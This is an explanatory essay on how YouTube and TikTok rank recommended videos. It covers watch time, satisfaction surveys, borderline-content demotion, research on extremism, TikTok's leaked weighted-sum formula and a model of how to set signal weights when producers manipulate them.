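Covington and Adams knew they were predicting a substitute for viewers' satisfaction, and they cite the use of predicted ratings to recommend films as a classic example. They found that the choice of substitute made a large difference in A/B tests but was very hard to judge from recorded data.

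One of their examples shows how accurate predictions can make bad recommendations. Someone who has just searched for Taylor Swift will probably choose their next video from the search results, so a model that knows about the search can predict that video well by copying the results page. But showing people their last search page as their YouTube home page performed very poorly. YouTube's engineers had to withhold the order of people's searches from the model, which made prediction harder but the recommendations more useful.

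### What watch time leaves out

Watch time gives every minute the same value, even if the viewer later regrets it. Goodrow conceded in 2021 that this was wrong, and described staying up late to watch random videos when he could have been learning a language or improving his cooking. Watch time can also favour a longer video when a shorter one is more useful. Someone who wants to reset a router is better off with a one-minute video than a ten-minute one with the same instructions, but the longer video can earn up to ten times as much watch time. Zhan and colleagues found a bias of this kind at Kuaishou, where recommendations moved steadily towards long videos over 11 months.

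The score in the 2016 paper also differed from the goal YouTube announced in 2012, which was to increase the time people spent on the whole site, including on the videos they watched next. Expected watch time per impression covers only the video that the viewer is deciding whether to click. A short comedy sketch that leads people to watch five more videos would get no credit for those, unless the final formula included another adjustment. YouTube had thus moved from satisfaction to time on the site, which it could measure, and then to predicted minutes on one video.

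By 2019, critics were describing YouTube as addictive and socially corrosive. The company was looking for a way to measure "quality watch time" and had begun surveying viewers to find out which minutes they valued.

### How creators responded

The best evidence of how creators first adapted comes from YouTube's own 2012 post. Some creators had told the company that they were making their videos shorter so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one. Others were making them longer, hoping to collect more minutes. YouTube advised against both. It said that a high share watched was a good sign but that its real aim was longer visits, and that a long video could lose its audience. The post is good evidence that creators were experimenting with length, but YouTube didn't report how many did so or whether it worked. The switch may well have made YouTube's videos longer in general, but showing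 that would take measurements of video length before and after 2012.

Goodrow told Businessworld that most videos with misleading titles and thumbnails started to disappear. Creators who had lost income complained to him, which supports his claim. So does the arithmetic above, since videos that people quickly abandon get little watch time. But he was describing the success of his own project and gave no count of the misleading videos.

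In a later study, *Clickbait Works!*, Wilson used data that YouTube began giving creators in 2018 and found that click rate was by far the best predictor of how many views a new video would get from recommendations. If two videos have the same number of impressions, the one with the higher click rate will get more views however YouTube chose them, so this finding doesn't mean that YouTube had gone back to ranking by clicks. Still, it would give creators good reason to keep working on thumbnails.

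Critics have made the more serious charge that pursuing watch time led people towards political extremism. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* blames the billion-hour goal for this. It cites people who said recommendations had drawn them towards the far right, including a Brazilian teenager who was watching guitar lessons when YouTube suggested a guitar teacher who also made far-right videos. These accounts are evidence that YouTube recommended such videos to some people, but they can't show that watch time was the cause, because a recommender trained on clicks or likes might have suggested the same videos.

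In 2021 Goodrow replied that recent independent studies had found that YouTube's recommendations did not steer people towards extreme content, and that people's political viewing mostly reflected their existing preferences. However, YouTube had been reducing recommendations of what it called borderline content since 2019, so studies of the newer system may be weak evidence about the years when YouTube was pursuing a billion hours. A direct test of the charge would have to compare what similar people watched over a long period under different ranking rules, and only YouTube could have run it.

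In February 2026 Goodrow defended the goal before a jury in Los Angeles, in an addiction case brought by a 20-year-old woman who said that using social media since childhood had harmed her mental health. He told the court that YouTube was designed to give people value and not to maximise time, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). Yet in 2012 the company had told creators that it favoured videos that would increase the time people spent on YouTube. The two statements are compatible only if time is a good measure of value, which Goodrow argued in 2011 and partly withdrew ten years later.

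The jury found YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, liable in March, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. The plaintiff's lawyers had cited several features, including endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, so the verdict doesn't establish what the ranking rule contributed. In July, ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reported that YouTube had appealed.

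## YouTube's attempt to measure satisfaction

Watch time can't show whether someone enjoyed or regretted an evening of videos, so YouTube began asking viewers what they thought of the videos. Bergen and Shaw report in *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’* (2019) that the company changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. It also kept watch time as a signal.

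### Stars and valued watch time

YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. It then asks those who gave one or two stars why they rated it so low, and those who gave four or five can explain what was good, for instance that the video was inspirational or meaningful. YouTube counts time spent on a video as valued watch time only if the viewer gives it four or five stars.

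Like other platforms, YouTube uses a model to predict the ratings that viewers don't give. It keeps some ratings out of the training data and checks the predictions against them. It also predicts whether a viewer will like or share a video, because people are on average more satisfied with videos they like or share. Disliking a video or choosing "not interested" on a recommendation is evidence that a viewer does not want such videos.

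A simple way to estimate valued watch time would be to multiply the minutes someone is likely to watch by the probability that they would give a high rating. Here are two invented videos:

| Video | Expected minutes | Chance of four or five stars | Expected valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity feud | 10 | 40% | 4.0 |
| Cookery lesson | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |

Ranking by valued watch time instead of watch time puts the lesson first instead of the feud. But long videos still have an advantage. If everyone gives five stars to the one-minute video about resetting a router, it earns one valued minute per viewer. A ten-minute version that people watch to the end earns five if only half of them rate it highly. The cut-off also discards information, since it treats three stars the same as one and five the same as four.

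YouTube has not disclosed whether it calculates anything like this. It has defined valued watch time but has not published how the ranking score uses it, or how much weight it has compared with ordinary watch time. It also has not published how many viewers it surveys, how many answer, or how accurate its predictions are. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether YouTube's predictions are better than the weak ones that one platform described to Cunningham and colleagues.

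Creators have to guess how YouTube ranks videos. In November 2025 Mario Joos, a consultant to several very large channels, proposed that YouTube now ranks them by "expected satisfied watch time per click from impressions", as PPC Land reported. He had noticed that seven major channels making Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos, all lost many viewers starting on 7 September. YouTube gave no explanation. The shared date suggests that YouTube changed something, but a fall in views is weak evidence for any particular formula.

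### Who answers the surveys

A survey can mislead if some kinds of viewers answer more often than others. Suppose 1,000 people watch a video, and 100 of them are fans of its creator. If 90% of the fans and 40% of the others would give it a high rating, then 45% of all viewers would. But if 10% of the fans and only 1% of the others answer the survey, YouTube will receive about ten answers from fans and nine from everyone else. About 66% of those answers will be high ratings.

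A model can correct much of this error if its data identifies the fans, for example through their subscriptions, because it can learn a separate rate for each group. It can't correct for differences that its data doesn't record, such as a habit of answering only when a video was delightful or infuriating. Checking predictions against answers that YouTube held back from training doesn't solve this problem. Those answers also came from people who chose to respond, so the model could predict them perfectly and still be wrong about everyone else.

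Bergen and Shaw's article gives some evidence that loyalty affects ratings, but no survey data. They write that loyal viewers typically click "like" and give glowing survey responses, particularly for stars. Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford University, told them about Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also organise to push ratings down. Large numbers of people clicked "dislike" on YouTube's video reviewing 2018 to protest against the company's policies for creators.

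Even if every viewer answered the survey honestly, the answers would leave a lot out. Someone might give four stars to each of thirty videos and still wish they had gone to bed after the fifth. They might also give five stars to health advice that later turns out to be wrong. The survey covers one video, so it is better suited to finding misleading thumbnails than to measuring satisfaction over months. YouTube also surveys only the person who watched, whose opinions may affect other people.

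### The 2019 ranking system

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail how YouTube combined engagement and satisfaction into one score. The system ranked a few hundred candidates to follow the video that someone was already watching. For each candidate, it predicted engagement responses (clicks and time spent watching) and satisfaction responses (such as likes, dismissals and ratings).

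One neural network can make all these predictions. In the usual design, the tasks share the network's lower layers, and each has its own layers only at the top. This saves computation but can work badly when the tasks have little in common. For instance, a striking thumbnail may help predict a click but not what the viewer will think of the video afterwards.

YouTube instead used several small networks, called experts, and gave each task a gate that decides how much to use each of them. Each task receives a mixture of the experts' outputs:

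mixture for task k = g₁·f₁ + g₂·f₂ + … + gₙ·fₙ

Here f₁ to fₙ are the outputs of the n experts, and g₁ to gₙ are the shares that the gate for task k gives them. The shares add up to 1, and the gate recalculates them for each viewer and video. Each expert really outputs a long list of numbers, but suppose there are only two experts and they output the single numbers 2 and 10. If the gate for clicks gives them shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the click task receives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8. If the gate for ratings gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the rating task receives 8.4, so the two tasks get different information from the same experts.

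Training adjusts the experts and gates together. In YouTube's system, the satisfaction tasks came to rely heavily on a small group of experts, while some engagement tasks shared several experts. Training had a 20% chance of a failure that left gates using few of the experts. The engineers fixed this by switching off each expert with a probability of 10% during training.

YouTube tested the design in live experiments. It measured engagement by the time people spent watching recommended videos and satisfaction by the ratings they gave in surveys. The size of each model is the number of multiplications it contains, which is the main cost of running it:

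| Model | Multiplications | Engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared layers | 3.7 million | baseline | baseline |
| Shared layers, larger | 6.1 million | +0.1% | +1.89% |
| Four experts | 3.7 million | +0.20% | +1.22% |
| Eight experts | 6.1 million | +0.45% | +3.07% |

A fair comparison uses models of the same size. Of the two larger models, the one with experts did better by 0.35 percentage points on engagement and 1.18 on satisfaction. Making the ordinary network larger, without adding experts, produced more than half of the total gain in satisfaction. Engagement and satisfaction both rose, so YouTube could accept these improvements without deciding how many minutes of viewing a better rating was worth.

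#### Correcting for position

People tend to click on videos near the top of a list whether or not they are the best ones. A model trained on those clicks will therefore favour whatever the previous system put at the top. YouTube added a small side network that receives a video's position and the type of device, and combined its output with that of the main network:

s = appeal of the video + effect of its position

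As in the 2016 model, e^s is the odds of a click. Suppose being first in the list adds 1 to s, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, and being ninth adds nothing. If 10% of viewers click on a video in first place, its odds are 0.111, but they would be 0.041 without the effect of position. If 5% click on another video in ninth place, its odds are 0.053. The second video is therefore more appealing, even though viewers click on it half as often.

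When the system ranks new candidates, it leaves the position out. This correction raised the engagement measure by 0.24% in a live experiment. The simpler, common method of giving the main network the position as another input lowered the measure by 0.07%.

#### Combining the predictions

The system combined its predictions by what Zhao and colleagues call weighted multiplication, with weights that staff tuned by hand. They do not print the formula, but a common form raises each prediction to a power. With only two predictions it would be:

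score = E(minutes)^w1 × P(like)^w2

In the invented example from the first section, the lecture has 6 expected minutes and a 0.04 probability of a like, while the quarrel has 3 minutes and a probability of 0.10. If w1 is 1 and w2 is 0.5, the lecture scores 1.20 and the quarrel 0.95. Raising w2 to 1 reverses the order, with 0.24 for the lecture and 0.30 for the quarrel. The switch happens when w2 is about 0.76, a value no easier to arrive at by reasoning than the weight of 34 for comments in the earlier example.

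Multiplication makes the rule more stable in one respect. If a new model doubles every predicted probability of a like, all the scores rise by the same factor and the order stays the same, whereas in a weighted sum the order could change. Even with multiplication, the order can change if the probability rises for only some videos, for example because the makers of quarrel videos get better at asking for likes.

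Staff chose the weights that gave the best results on both engagement and satisfaction. But if new weights raise ratings and lower watch time, staff have to decide which matters more, as YouTube's leaders did with views and watch time in 2012. Zhao and colleagues also found that results from tests on recorded data often differed from live results, so staff could not rely on those tests to choose the weights. YouTube later replaced the hand-set weights with a learned function.

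### Overriding the score

YouTube doesn't want to recommend some videos even though they satisfy the people who watch them. In January 2019 it announced that it would reduce recommendations of harmful misinformation and of "borderline content", which comes close to breaking its rules. Its examples were false cures for serious illnesses, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about historic events such as 9/11. YouTube expected the change to apply to less than 1% of its content. People could still find the videos by searching, and YouTube could still recommend them to a channel's subscribers.

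To identify such videos, YouTube asks human evaluators to judge whether they are inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or harmful, using public guidelines. Experts such as doctors help with specialist subjects. YouTube trains a model on these judgements, applies it to all videos, and demotes any that the model classifies as borderline. For news and information, it also promotes videos that are authoritative by the evaluators' standards.

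YouTube acknowledges that someone may report being very satisfied with a flat-earth video. Better surveys would not have moved the video down that person's list, because a more accurate prediction of their rating would move it up. YouTube chose to let a separate judgement overrule the satisfaction score. Redefining satisfaction so that false beliefs counted against it would have made an already vague idea vaguer. The separate judgement also lets staff change how the system treats conspiracy videos without changing how it ranks cookery lessons.

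The difficulty then lies in defining borderline content precisely, rather than in defining the ranking score. Someone has to write guidelines that separate harmful misinformation from unpopular opinion, and software has to apply them. In 2019 Reza Zadeh, whose company Matroid sold video-analysis software, told Bergen and Shaw that such software could find every video about the moon landing but struggled to tell which ones denied it.

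YouTube reported that the change cut by 70% the time US viewers spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. By 2021, borderline content reached through recommendations made up less than 1% of viewing, and the company aimed to get it below 0.5%. The 70% fall is large enough that the demotion probably caused most of it. But YouTube decides which videos count as borderline, so the figure may leave out those its classifier missed.

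*A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020), by outside researchers, also describes an encouraging overall fall in recommendations of conspiracy videos. But it warns that averages hide large differences between people, and that viewers with a history of watching these videos could still be recommended many more of them.

YouTube was also changing how it measured success across the company. According to Bergen and Shaw's unnamed sources, it had introduced two internal metrics in the previous two years. One was the total time people spent on YouTube, including time spent reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", which was supposed to identify videos that did something more constructive than keep people looking at their phones. Both metrics influenced recommendations, search results, advertising and payments to creators.

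In April 2019 YouTube had not yet decided how to calculate quality watch time. It may be the same measure as valued watch time, which the company described in 2021, but YouTube has not confirmed this. The other metric was a broader measure of engagement, so the company was adding a measure of quality while still caring about time spent.

### Recommendations and political extremism

The charge that YouTube led people towards extremism has two versions. In a "filter bubble", viewers mostly get videos that agree with their existing views. In a "rabbit hole", those videos also become more extreme as people keep watching. Researchers have looked for both with automated accounts, browsing records and randomised experiments.

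#### Automated accounts

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues trained 100,000 automated accounts for *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023). Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political groups, ranging from very left to very right. It then recorded its home page and followed the "up next" recommendations through 20 videos. The researchers estimated a video's slant from the prominent political figures followed by people who shared it on Twitter, on a scale from −1 (only figures on the left) to +1 (only figures on the right).

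There was clear evidence of a partial filter bubble. The first video on the home page matched the account's group 58% of the time for very-left accounts and 65.5% for very-right ones. The evidence for a rabbit hole was much weaker. Over the 20 videos, the average slant of like-minded videos moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left accounts and from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right ones.

Haroon and colleagues also counted recommendations of 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had listed as politically problematic. These channels made up only 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, but 36% of the accounts were recommended at least one of them. The list included socialist and religious conservative channels as well as those promoting white identity or the QAnon conspiracy theory, so the figures don't directly measure extremism.

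Other audits reached different conclusions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) reports that Ledwich and Zaitsev examined about 800 political channels and found that recommendations favoured mainstream and neutral ones. Haroon and colleagues point out that this audit used accounts with no viewing history, so it could not show what YouTube recommends to someone who already watches extreme videos.

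Researchers even disagree about which political side YouTube's recommendations favor. Haroon and colleagues found a lean to the right, partly because accounts trained on centrist videos received more right-leaning recommendations than left-leaning or moderate ones. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 automated accounts, found the opposite. The two studies categorized political videos differently, which may explain some of the difference. YouTube also keeps changing the system that audits measure.

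#### Browsing records

Unlike automated accounts, which follow every recommendation, people choose what to watch and often arrive from elsewhere. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies of real users. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tracked web browsing in a large representative sample and found that people often reached YouTube videos through links on other sites. Those who watched radical videos also tended to seek similar material elsewhere. Chen, Nyhan and others used a browser extension to record what a national sample watched. They found that few people watched extreme channels, and those who did tended to subscribe to them already.

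These results suggest that people's own preferences explain a lot of extreme viewing. They don't rule out that a recommendation introduced someone to a channel before they subscribed, since a record that begins after the introduction can't show how it happened.

#### Randomised experiments

Liu and colleagues tested the effect on people's opinions directly, in four experiments with 8,883 participants. They could not change YouTube, so they built a site that looked like it and used its real videos and recommendations. In the first three experiments, participants watched an initial video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose further videos, up to five in all. After each video, the site offered four more. For a random half of participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched. For the rest, two took each side.

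The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The liberal share of the videos people chose fell by 12 percentage points among conservatives, about what would happen if people picked at random from the four videos, and rose by 6 points among liberals. But opinions hardly moved. The experiments could reliably detect average effects of about 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and nearly all the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from one minimum-wage experiment, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 toward the conservative end of the scale, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05.

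The fourth experiment tested the rabbit-hole hypothesis by assigning people a sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Liu and colleagues again found no substantial effect on opinions. They also analysed transcripts and found that YouTube's actual recommendations did not become steadily more extreme, and that extreme videos tended to lead to slightly more moderate ones.

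These experiments are the best evidence so far on how recommendations affect opinions, and they count against the idea that a short session radicalises most viewers. They are weaker evidence about the effects of years of viewing, because the average session lasted 23 minutes. They could also miss a large effect on a few people. If recommendations moved 1% of viewers halfway across the scale and didn't affect anyone else, the average would change by only 0.005, far too little for these experiments to detect.

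Most of the disagreement is therefore about how to interpret small averages, and about rare viewers whom most of the studies describe poorly. Haroon and colleagues find it worrying that a third of accounts encountered a problematic channel, while Liu and colleagues emphasise that even a strongly slanted recommender barely changed opinions, and they can both be right. None of these studies can test whether satisfaction surveys made recommendations less extreme, because YouTube demoted borderline content during the same period and outsiders could not vary the two separately.

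### The changes of 2026

YouTube now lists long-term satisfaction as one of its algorithm's two goals, along with helping viewers find videos they want to watch. Three changes in 2026 affected what creators and viewers see, but only the one to Shorts changed how YouTube ranks videos in an existing feed.

On 24 August YouTube began to count a public view as soon as a video starts to play. Before then, someone had to watch an ordinary video for at least 30 seconds for the view to count, according to *Your YouTube views are about to go up, but there's a catch* (McNeal, 2026). Shorts had followed the new rule since March 2025. YouTube kept the old count for creators as "engaged views". *YouTube Will Change How It Counts Views For Long-Video Formats* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that creators' earnings did not change.

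This changed a public metric, and YouTube announced no change to ranking with it. It could still affect what creators make. Shah (2026) reports in *YouTube view metrics overhaul sparks creator backlash over clickbait* that some feared it would encourage misleading titles and thumbnails, because a viewer who leaves after a second now adds as much to the public count as one who stays to the end. Misleading videos should still do badly in recommendations that depend on watch time and ratings. But YouTube said it wanted the new count to help creators show their value to brands, and creators who sell sponsorships may care about the public number too.

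On 1 October YouTube announced that it would favour original videos more strongly when recommending Shorts. *YouTube updates Shorts algorithm to put more focus on original content* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that channels that mainly re-upload other people's clips will probably reach fewer viewers. Narration that only describes what is on screen does not make a clip original, and nor do small technical edits or bulk changes from a template. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube To Cut Reach Of Channels Reposting Barely Changed Clips* adds that YouTube will reassess channels that move to original work, but that YouTube gave no start date for the update.

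This does change the ranking, for a reason that viewers' ratings probably wouldn't reflect. Someone who enjoys a copied clip may give it the same five stars as the original, because they don't know or care who made it. But YouTube has reason to care, because creators who lose their audience to copies may stop making videos. As with borderline content, YouTube is adding a judgement about the source or content of a video to its predictions of what viewers will like. It has not published how large the reduction is or where in the ranking process it applies.

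Also in October, YouTube introduced custom feeds, which viewers define in their own words. It had begun offering a single such feed in the US in May. Viewers can now save three, or eight with YouTube Premium, but only in English and in the US, according to Engadget's *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?*. YouTube describes the feeds as saved searches that go beyond keywords and can start from a topic or a mood.

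Custom feeds let viewers state a goal that YouTube would otherwise have to infer from their behaviour. Some requests are easier to turn into a calculation than others. One of YouTube's examples, quoted in BGR's *Your YouTube Feed Can Finally Be Customized*, is a request for guided meditations under ten minutes, and software can easily check the length. Another is a request for "something different beyond my usual feed", which leaves YouTube to decide what counts as different and how different is too much.

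YouTube has kept the ordinary home feed alongside the custom ones and has announced no new ranking rule for it. But videos that people watch in a custom feed enter their watch history, as The News International's *YouTube custom feeds could finally fix your homepage* points out. A viewer who sets up a feed of meditations may therefore find more of them on the home page, even though its ranking rule is the same.

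## TikTok's formula and the choice of weights

YouTube's engineers disclosed in 2019 that their system combined its predictions by multiplying them, but they did not publish the weights. *How TikTok reads your mind*, Smith's December 2021 article in the New York Times, described a leaked document about the ranking rule of TikTok, a short-video app created by the Chinese company ByteDance. The document contains a weighted sum with four terms, but it also omits the values of the weights.

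### The leaked document

TikTok's engineers in Beijing wrote the document, headed "TikTok Algo 101", to explain the recommender to colleagues without technical training. A TikTok spokeswoman confirmed that it was genuine, according to Pixel Envy's *That Secret TikTok Document Obtained by the New York Times*. Gizmodo reprinted the formula:

score = P(like) · V(like) + P(comment) · V(comment) + E(playtime) · V(playtime) + P(play) · V(play)

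The New York Times did not define the symbols. *What Makes TikTok Tick* takes P and E to be a model's predictions of what the user will do, and V to be the value the company puts on each response. On this reading, E(playtime) is the time the user will probably spend watching. Gizmodo took it to be the length of the video, but TikTok knows that length and would not need to estimate it. P(play) is apparently the chance that the user plays the video at all, though it is unclear what this means in a feed where videos start automatically.

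The document listed four goals: "user value", "long-term user value", "creator value" and "platform value". It called adding daily active users the "ultimate goal", and named two measures that the system optimised to reach it: retention (whether a user comes back) and time spent.

Internal messages that came to light later fit this account. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) describes TikTok's tests of a tool that was supposed to help teenagers spend less time on the app. Average use fell only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and another employee said the goal was to contribute to daily active users and retention.

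The four terms do not match the four goals. Play time contributes directly to time spent, but no term predicts whether the user will return next week or whether a creator will keep making videos. TikTok may have allowed for these goals in the values, for example by putting a high value on comments because people who comment tend to come back. TikTok has said that it weights behaviours by their value to the user, but outsiders can't check this without knowing the weights.

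### How close the formula is to the real rule

According to the document, the equation was "highly simplified" and the real one was much more complicated but followed the same logic. Since TikTok confirmed the document, it is good evidence that a weighted sum was at the core of TikTok's ranking in 2021, but it is much weaker evidence about which signals mattered most.

TikTok's public explanation from the year before named other signals. Tech Brew (2020) reports that the strong ones included watching a video to the end, sharing it and following its creator. The formula has no separate term for any of these, or for pressing "Not Interested", which would presumably need a negative weight. TikTok also listed the user's language, country and device as weak signals, but these are more likely to be inputs to the prediction models than terms in the sum.

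Zeyi Yang, a reporter at the news site Protocol, found TikTok's formula and the same wording in a Chinese document that had been circulating since January 2021, according to Pixel Envy. The app's name was hidden, but the document seemed to describe Douyin, ByteDance's version of TikTok for China. The two apps may well have shared a ranking method, or ByteDance may have been reusing a general lesson on recommenders, in which case the formula would be weaker evidence of how either app worked in detail.

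Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for the New York Times, thought it gave little detail about how TikTok makes its predictions. He called the recommender "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff" in an email quoted in FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021). He attributed TikTok's advantage to its huge volume of data and to users willing to watch whatever the app recommends.

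Outsiders have had to look for indirect evidence of the weights. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan notes that videos under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok after the company allowed longer ones. He suggests that the ranking may favour short videos because people are more likely to finish them. This is plausible, but viewers may also just like short videos.

### Retraining the US system

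In January 2026 a new company, the TikTok USDS Joint Venture, took over TikTok's US app, following a 2024 law that required ByteDance to give up control of the app or have it banned. The venture's three lead investors, Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX, hold 15% each, and ByteDance kept 19.9%. ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm and licenses a copy to the venture, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis summarised by Legis1. The venture promised to "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on data from US users.

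Retraining a model means fitting it again to new data. If the US system still resembles the 2021 formula, retraining will change the predictions (P and E) but not necessarily the values (V), so the feed could change even if nobody adjusts the values. If Americans comment more readily than people elsewhere, for example, a model trained only on Americans' data will predict more comments. Comments will then have more influence on the order, as they did in the lecture and quarrel example when every comment prediction doubled.

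Little is known about what the venture has done. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), a Justice Department opinion from July, accepted that retraining was under way, but its evidence was a letter that the venture's own general counsel had sent in March. In a May letter to the venture, US senator Edward Markey (2026) complained that it had not explained whether the retraining would cover the whole recommender or only parts of it, what data it would use, or when it would happen.

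The *Tan v. Trump Motion to Amend* (2026) goes further and alleges that the US company and ByteDance still share machine-learning models. One of the petitioners is a former employee who may have first-hand knowledge, but the other two own shares in TikTok's competitors. These are allegations, not court findings.

Within days of the change of ownership, users complained about censorship and the performance of their posts. Social Media Today's *Will TikTok Change Under its New US Ownership?* said it was impossible to tell how many of these problems were real. Even a real change in the feed would not show that the venture had changed the weights, since new predictions, moderation rules or technical faults could also have caused it.

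### Why weighted sums are popular

A weighted sum takes very little computation. TikTok's simplified formula needs four multiplications per video once the predictions are ready, whereas the smaller prediction model in YouTube's 2019 experiments contained 3.7 million multiplications.

The formula is easy to read and adjust. If staff see that most of a video's score comes from play time, they can reduce that weight and see the effect straight away, without retraining a model. A learned function may rank better, but it often has no single number that staff can change when they dislike the results.

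In *Choosing the Right Weights*, Smitha Milli, Emma Pierson and Nikhil Garg add that automated methods of setting weights usually can't anticipate how creators will respond, and that people may be better at it. An engineer might guess that a high weight on comments will lead creators to pick fights, even if the existing data contains no sign of it.

Choosing the weights is still difficult. Multiplying all four by the same positive number leaves the order unchanged, so one of them can be fixed at 1. Testing every combination of ten values for each of the other three would take 1,000 experiments, and with ten signals instead of four it would take a billion.

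### A video that no weights can put first

Some orders are impossible to produce with a weighted sum, however long staff spend on the weights. Suppose a platform wants its videos to be both fun and useful, and gives three invented videos these marks out of ten:

| Video | Fun | Useful | Score with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Score with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Score with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
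| Prank | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Kitchen chemistry | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tax advice | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The chemistry video is the only one with any merit on both goals, but no weights of zero or more will put it first. The prank and the tax advice average 5 for fun and 5 for usefulness, so their average score is 5w1 + 5w2. This is more than the chemistry video's 4w1 + 4w2 unless both weights are zero. At least one of the two must score as much as their average, so at least one of them beats the chemistry video.

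A balanced video can rank first if its marks are high enough. With 6 marks on each goal, the chemistry video would come first whenever fun had between 40% and 60% of the total weight.

Watching the prank and then the tax advice gives an average of 5 on each goal, which is better than the 4 on each from watching two chemistry videos. That could justify rejecting the chemistry video, but the weighted sum does not produce this mixture. If fun has 51% of the weight, every video like the prank ranks above every video like the tax advice, and at 49% the order reverses. A tiny change in the weights could replace most of a feed. Real videos vary more than these, so the change would usually be less abrupt, but a platform that wants a mixture has to add a separate step to create one.

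Multiplying the two marks, as YouTube did with its predictions in 2019, gives the chemistry video 16 points and the other two zero. But a video with no fun in it could then never win, however useful it was.

### Faithful signals and noisy ones

If a platform does use a weighted sum, a natural way to set the weights is to give the most to the signals that best reflect what users value. Milli, Pierson and Garg show that this can be a mistake. Their model has one user and two producers, each with one video. One video is worth more to the user, by which they mean what the user would think of it on reflection. The platform predicts several behaviours, such as clicks and likes, and ranks the videos by a weighted sum of the predictions. For each video, the prediction of behaviour j is:

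prediction = value + bias + noise + effort

The bias is the user's tendency to show that behaviour for reasons other than value, such as clicking on a video out of curiosity. The noise is the error from training a model on limited data. The effort is whatever the producer does to attract the behaviour without improving the video, such as writing a misleading title.

Each behaviour has three properties in the model:

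- Value-faithfulness (VF) is how much higher the prediction is, on average, for the better video than for the worse one when neither producer makes any effort. Likes are more faithful than clicks if people click on good and bad videos alike but mostly like the good ones.
- Variance (σ²) measures the size of the noise. It tends to be larger for rare behaviours, because the model has fewer examples to learn from.
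- Strategy-robustness (A) is how costly the behaviour is for producers to manipulate. An effort of e costs ½ · A · e², so each further bit of manipulation costs more than the last.

The user does well if the better video comes first. Without manipulation, the probability of this is

P(better video first) = Φ( Σ w·VF / √(2 · Σ w²σ²) )

where the sums run over the behaviours. The top of the fraction is the better video's average lead in score. The bottom is the standard deviation of the noise in that lead, and the 2 is there because both videos' predictions contain noise. Φ is the function that turns a number of standard deviations into a probability under a normal distribution, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

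Raising the weight on a behaviour increases the lead in proportion to VF, but it also increases the variance of the score in proportion to w · σ². At the best weights, every behaviour must offer the same gain in lead for each unit of added variance, since otherwise the platform could improve the ranking by moving some weight from one to another. VF / (w · σ²) is therefore the same for all of them, which gives the main result:

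best weight ∝ VF / σ²

Suppose clicks have a faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1, while likes have a faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 8. The ratio of faithfulness to variance is 1 / 1 = 1 for clicks and 2 / 8 = 0.25 for likes. Scaling these ratios to add up to 1 gives weights of 0.8 for clicks and 0.2 for likes, so likes get a quarter of the weight of clicks even though they are more faithful.

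| Choice of weights | Clicks | Likes | Average lead | Standard deviation of noise | Better video first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes only | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 69% |
| In proportion to faithfulness | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 2.71 | 73% |
| Clicks only | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 76% |
| Best weights | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.39 | 81% |

Weighting by faithfulness alone does worse here than ignoring likes. Giving likes a small weight does better than either, because it adds more information than noise.

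The best weights also change as the platform collects data. If four times as many examples reduced the variance of likes from 8 to 2, both ratios would be 1 and the two signals should have equal weight, even though a like would mean the same thing as before. A platform that wants to keep a stable balance between goals may therefore have to keep changing its weights.

With more than two videos, the result is less exact. Milli, Pierson and Garg simulated lists in which the user valued some videos and not others. The formula's weights closely matched the best ones when all the valued videos attracted the same responses on average, but differed clearly from them when the valued videos varied in the responses they attracted.

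### When producers manipulate the signals

Now suppose producers can make an effort to attract clicks and likes. Each one gains from coming first and pays the cost of the effort. A producer will keep adding effort until a little more costs as much as it is worth, which happens at

effort on a behaviour = f · w / A

where f is how much a small increase in score raises the chance of coming first. Producers therefore put more effort into behaviours that have a high weight or are cheap to manipulate.

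Both producers make the same effort, because they face the same weights, find each behaviour equally hard to manipulate, and can only raise their own chance of coming first by lowering the other's by the same amount. Their scores therefore rise equally, and the order of the videos does not change. The best weights for the user are the same as before and do not depend on how easily producers can manipulate each behaviour.

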